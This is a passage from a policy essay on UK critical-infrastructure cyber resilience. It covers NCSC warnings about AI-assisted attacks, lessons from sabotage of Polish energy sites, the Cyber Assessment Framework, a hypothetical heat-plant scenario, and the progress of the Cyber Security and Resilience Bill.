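That connection needs more support than Ellison gives it. In sabotage like that in Poland, the attacker must move from one compromised system to the next until they reach one that controls a turbine. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give little or no help at that stage. More recent evidence supports Ellison's view better. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* cites the Institute's own research showing rapid progress by AI agents on realistic attack scenarios. techUK reports that by April 2026 the Institute had also found that frontier capabilities were doubling every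 four months, rather than every eight as before. These results make AI-assisted sabotage more plausible, though success in a test environment may not carry over to a power station.

AI might give states new abilities, and it might separately spread existing abilities to weaker groups. Horne was fairly restrained about the first possibility in April 2026. His CYBERUK warning, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*, was about the exploitation of "existing vulnerabilities at scale" rather than a new kind of attack.

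The attacks in Poland suggest how AI might help a state attack on a larger scale. The attackers' automation was crude. When it failed on one device at a wind or solar farm, it did not go on to the remaining devices in that part of the network. At the second heat and power plant, the attackers failed to reach some equipment because they tried the wrong port, the numbered channel through which a device accepts connections. An AI agent that could work out what had gone wrong and try again might have done more damage at more sites. That would have helped the group, but it had already found its way from a wind farm to a turbine on its own. Fear of retaliation, which AI does not reduce, is probably the main thing holding such a state back.

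AI could make more difference to state-aligned groups. The NCSC has warned that pro-Russia hacktivists have been targeting small industrial control systems in North America and Europe since early 2024. Most of this activity was technically unsophisticated, though some victims in the US suffered limited physical disruption. In another alert, the NCSC said Russian-aligned groups motivated by ideology were now targeting operational technology in the UK. These groups already want to cause disruption but lack skill.

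The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, argued in the government's April letter that this shortage was easing. She said AI models were becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise", such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, Computer Weekly reports. If she is right, more people will be able to attempt a severe attack even if no state becomes more aggressive. Hacktivists would still need to learn how a particular plant works and which controller to stop, and have the patience to wait inside its network.

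Ellison warns about highly capable attackers, but a lower barrier to entry would mainly help those who are not yet highly capable. The two ideas are compatible if AI makes some hacktivists highly capable. Ellison does not say whether he expects that in the published parts of the blog.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The people who make and run software can use the same AI models as attackers to find its flaws. Horne has said that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use such tools themselves, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. TechRadar reports him saying that models such as Mythos could be a "net positive" for UK cyber defence, provided they prove secure. The AI Security Institute and the NCSC have jointly argued for using AI in defence, including to harden systems and improve threat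 detection.

Thompson is gloomier, saying that the balance is shifting towards attackers faster than most organisations' strategies have adapted. He gives no measurements, and he works for a company that sells IT services. His view conflicts less with Horne's than it seems to, because he is describing organisations as they are now, while Horne is making a conditional claim about the long term.

Others doubt that AI changes much about what defenders should do. Demain, a commentator quoted alongside Horne in Infosecurity Magazine, says AI is making attacks on previously unknown flaws more common, but still thinks that round-the-clock monitoring and correct configuration are among the easiest ways to remain a hard target. The UK's data protection regulator has published advice on AI-enabled attacks, and Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that none of the regulator's recommendations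 is unique to AI, although AI makes them more important. The Polish attacks support this view, since an operator could have discovered without a frontier model that its controllers still had default passwords.

The Polish wind and solar farms were not using protections that were available for their equipment. At most of the farms, the attackers corrupted controllers whose maker had added a feature that checks whether new software is genuine. The feature was off by default, and none of the farms whose controllers supported it had turned it on. It also had a flaw that let attackers bypass it. The maker had fixed the flaw in a later version of the software, but none of the farms was running that version.

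## What Ellison asks of operators, boards and Parliament

Ellison asks operators to plan for attackers getting in despite their defences, which is harder than changing a default password, something they can do in an afternoon. He also wants Parliament to set security requirements that regulators can enforce. Most of the NCSC's advice is useful whether or not the attacker has AI. It helps least where AI exposes flaws in industrial equipment faster than anyone can repair them.

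### Why operators should plan to run under attack

The NCSC called in April 2026 for resilience "rather than prevention alone", as Digital Watch put it, because defenders will not stop every severe attack. Ellison still supports prevention, and in his February post he named risk management, control over who can log in, and threat hunting (searching a network for intruders that alarms have missed) as key parts of meeting the CAF, according to IT Brief UK.

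"Prior planning is key", he wrote in the same post. Thompson, summarising the NCSC's position, explains that planning matters because staff cannot improvise complex measures under pressure. An engineer who has never disconnected a plant's control network, for example, does not know what else will stop working as a result.

Leaders are responsible for preparation because the hardest choices are business decisions. Disconnecting a water company's control systems might keep an intruder from the pumps, but it could also leave staff unable to monitor remote sites. A security manager can recommend disconnecting them but usually lacks the authority to order it or the budget to prepare for it. Some peers want to put more pressure on executives, and the House of Lords has discussed making them personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity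 bill*.

### What the guidance on severe threat recommends

Ellison directs operators to NCSC guidance on severe threat. Thompson summarises it as a few measures: mapping critical systems, planning for degraded IT and operational technology, rehearsing isolation and rebuilding, and understanding the trade-offs leaders will face.

Mapping comes first because operators cannot isolate or rebuild a system they have forgotten about. The NCSC (2025) has published separate guidance, with partner agencies abroad, on building and maintaining a record of operational technology. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, asks operators to list each piece of equipment's type, role, location and dependencies, and how critical it is. The British government has struggled with this itself. Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in March 2026 that the National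 Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, had found at least 228 legacy government systems whose vulnerability was unknown (Parallel Parliament, *Iranian State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

Running without IT can mean using pen and paper. The security company Rapid7 describes NCSC advice to think through analogue ways of communicating and coordinating if computers go offline. Losing operational technology is harder to plan for, because a power station may need extra trained staff to work its valves by hand, and some equipment cannot run safely without its controllers. The operator has to find out in advance which services it can keep going, at what level and for how long.

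Isolation means cutting connections so an intruder cannot spread. In its principles for connecting operational technology securely, the NCSC tells operators to harden the boundary around these systems, limit the damage from a break-in and have an isolation plan. Rebuilding means restoring machines from backups the attacker has not touched. Both need rehearsal, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

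Operators also need to agree before an attack who will make decisions during one, such as whether to shut systems down, so that they can spend the first hours responding. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes the NCSC's advice for organisations already under attack, which includes establishing governance and getting control of communications among the tasks of the first hours and days.

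### How the Cyber Assessment Framework works

The NCSC describes two ways to push organisations towards good security: detailed rules to follow closely, or principles to guide decisions. The CAF takes the second approach. It has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events and minimising the impact of incidents. Each objective contains principles, which break down into specific outcomes. An assessor uses indicators of good practice to judge whether the organisation has achieved each outcome.

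NHS Digital's *Principle* quotes outcome D1.a, which requires an organisation to have an up-to-date response plan, based on a thorough risk assessment, that covers "a range of incident scenarios". The advantage of using outcomes is that a hospital and a gas network can meet the same standard with very different plans, but this wording leaves open how severe the scenarios must be.

Thompson says an organisation may satisfy the CAF in normal conditions without having considered how its risks and the response they require would change under sustained attack by a capable adversary. The guidance on severe threat advises operators to go back through the CAF's principles with such an attack in mind.

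### A hypothetical plant that meets the framework

Suppose a heat and power plant supplies a medium-sized town. Its operator controls passwords, monitors networks and backs up data every night. The response plan covers ransomware, a power cut and a dishonest employee, and the regulator is satisfied.

On a Monday in January, an attacker erases the office computers. The incident plan works well. Staff call in an outside response firm and begin restoring the servers while the turbine keeps running. On Wednesday the attacker returns through a contractor's remote connection and locks several turbine controllers.

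The plant's engineers could cut every outside connection, but the turbine's manufacturer diagnoses faults remotely, and nobody has tested how long the plant can manage without that help. The engineers have backups of the controllers' programs, but the laptop they use to load them was on the office network, and Monday's attack erased it. They also don't know whether the backups are clean, because the attacker may have been inside the plant's systems for months, as may have happened at the large plant in Poland.

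The shift manager thinks it is safest to stop the plant and rebuild everything, which would leave thousands of homes without heat in freezing weather. The plan does not specify whether she can order that. The chief executive has never considered the question, and the response firm is now busy with four other victims.

To prepare for this, the plant would need a spare laptop kept offline, a tested set of older backups, enough trained people for round-the-clock manual work, and a written decision about who can turn off the heat. It would also need a drill in which the attack lasts beyond the first day. A demanding assessor could ask for much of this under the current CAF, but the plant passed because everyone had imagined a shorter attack.

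### Ellison's case for legislation

In his April 2025 blog, Ellison says the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, the UK's only cross-sector cyber legislation, "went some way" towards protecting critical systems. He argues that attackers have since improved, so the law must change. He points to the Telecoms Security Act of 2021 as proof that regulation can help in one sector, although he gives no figures for its effect.

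He does not list the faults of the 2018 regulations, but each of the four changes he supports implies one.

- **Wider scope.** The law would cover data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. An attacker who breaks into one of these providers may reach many of its customers.
- **More tools for regulators.** Operators would have to report a broader range of significant incidents, so regulators would learn of more attacks.
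- **Power to update the rules.** Ministers could respond to new threats more quickly, for instance by extending the rules to new sectors.
- **Executive powers.** The government could act against a cyber threat when national security requires it.

Ellison cites the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides blood tests to NHS hospitals, as an example of the danger. He uses it to show how far health care depends on online technology, but it also supports the first change, because the victim was a supplier. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that an attack on an NHS supplier that month led to 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures being postponed.

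### Where the Bill and the Action Plan stand

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it is still not law in early December 2026. Peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation works and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Lords are due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*).

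Under the Bill, a regulated organisation would have to notify the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also have to report some significant breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, which could expose a saboteur who is still waiting to act. But because the deadlines run from when the organisation knows it has an incident, a rule like this would not have made the smaller Polish plant report an attack any sooner, since it at first blamed a contractor for its stopped turbine.

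The National Cyber Action Plan, which covers the wider economy, is even later. It began as a national cyber strategy due by the end of 2025. The government renamed it and had it nearly ready in July 2026, but postponed it when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. Officials missed another target in mid-November and now aim for 9 December, according to *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). The separate Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the government's own systems, came out in January 2026.

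### Whether these measures answer faster attacks

A plan for running a plant by hand is useful however the attacker got in, so better AI does not make it obsolete. Faster attacks make advance decisions more valuable, since a board cannot meet to discuss isolating systems while malware is spreading. In repairing flaws, though, speed gives the advantage to whoever finds them first.

Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He reasons that as skilled people use AI to find flaws in technical debt, the insecure or outdated code that has built up over decades, software makers release many fixes close together, and every organisation has to install them quickly. The NCSC advises organisations to start with systems that face the internet, automate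 updates where possible and prepare to patch more often.

A turbine controller usually can't update itself overnight the way an office laptop can. Installing an update may require stopping the machine, and a plant that heats homes may be able to do that only during summer maintenance. Engineers also need to test the update first, since a faulty one could halt production or interfere with a safety system. Some owners must wait for the equipment's manufacturer to approve a fix, and others have equipment that will never get one. Okoone notes that the designers of many such systems put reliability and safety ahead of cyber defence.

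The NCSC's advice still helps such a plant, which can patch the firewall at the edge of its network this week and wait until summer to patch the controller behind it. The agency also warns that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if its owner cannot secure it. Acting on that warning could take a power station years of planning and construction. Until then, the plant has to rely on isolation and manual operation to make up for slow patching. Neither protects it completely, and isolation comes too late if an intruder has already reached the controllers.

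The Bill does less about speed. A warning within 24 hours might protect later victims of a new technique, but it would come too late for the first. The government has also proposed an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, further legislation and consultation with industry will have to follow, so the amendment is unlikely to change anything at a plant soon. The government's £130 million for AI-based defence is a more direct response, but Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that its success depends on execution as well as technology.

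### Objections to the approach

Many organisations ignore good advice. The Cyber Resilience Pledge had 60 signatories by July 2026, including Microsoft and Vodafone, but SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) points out that it has no means of enforcement. Jaguar Land Rover and the Co-op, both recent victims of serious attacks, had not signed. Even willing operators may struggle to work out what Ellison's "act now" requires of them, a question the compliance company ISMS.online raises about his February post. Ellison's answer is the Bill, and in the same post he called for clear requirements "enforced by effective regulators", which concedes that advice has not been enough.

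The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, concludes that the government "appears complacent" and the country is underprepared. According to Martin, the committee thinks the Bill would provide a useful baseline but is too limited in scope, and it wants regulators to have enough resources to enforce the rules. Most of the public sector falls outside the Bill, although Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that government and the public sector have "extremely low levels of resilience".

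The House of Lords National Resilience Committee recommends a statutory duty on public and private organisations to carry out routine stress tests, which would turn part of the NCSC's advice into law. It also criticises existing plans for assuming a single emergency when several could happen at once or set each other off. A drill for the hypothetical plant could combine a cyber attack with a cold spell and a fuel shortage. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) describes the proposed duty more narrowly, as proportionate requirements for business with statutory duties for companies essential to national resilience. Either version would cover the operators Ellison is most concerned about.

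Operators can also fairly complain that they did not write the insecure software they depend on. A power company can change a password but not a controller's code. Whitehouse largely agrees, and blames a market that does not reward secure products. Bringing critical suppliers under the Bill would help with some of this. In August the government also suggested a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a ban could keep out a supplier the government distrusts, but it would probably do little about a trusted one that ships carelessly written code. For equipment already in place, the practical answer is still to limit what an attacker can reach from it.

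Preparation is also expensive, and a company may pay for spare equipment it never uses. The committee replies that preparing costs much less than repairing the damage, and puts the cost of recovering from cyber attacks at £14.7 billion a year. That figure does not show how much of the loss a given amount of preparation would prevent. Operators also have less reason to prepare than the country does, because customers bear much of the harm when the heat goes off. That is a good argument for regulation, and perhaps for public money. So far the help goes mostly to small firms and does not cover costs such as new controllers for a power station. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announces a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification for small and medium-sized businesses.

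Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, told a parliamentary hearing in January 2026 that resilience alone would not deter hostile states, according to The Record's *UK leaders warned country risks 'absorbing' cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). He is probably right, since a state that faces no consequences for a failed attack can try again. That is a reason for ministers to add deterrence, but a plant would still need a way to keep running if deterrence failed.

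The complaint about slow government is the hardest to answer. The Bill has been in development for more than five years, since before ChatGPT was released. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans did not match the severity of the threat. Many MPs seem to agree. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey of MPs by the security company NCC Group, in which 51% said the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks and 47% said it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. The survey measures political opinion rather than the state of the country's defences, and NCC Group sells security services.

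The Cabinet Office told Martin that the government is already doing what the committee asks, by involving local, regional and national bodies in building resilience. Ellison's support for a power to update the rules is a better reply, because ministers could then extend the rules without another Bill. Ministers would still have to use the power promptly, and regulators would need the staff to enforce the changes.
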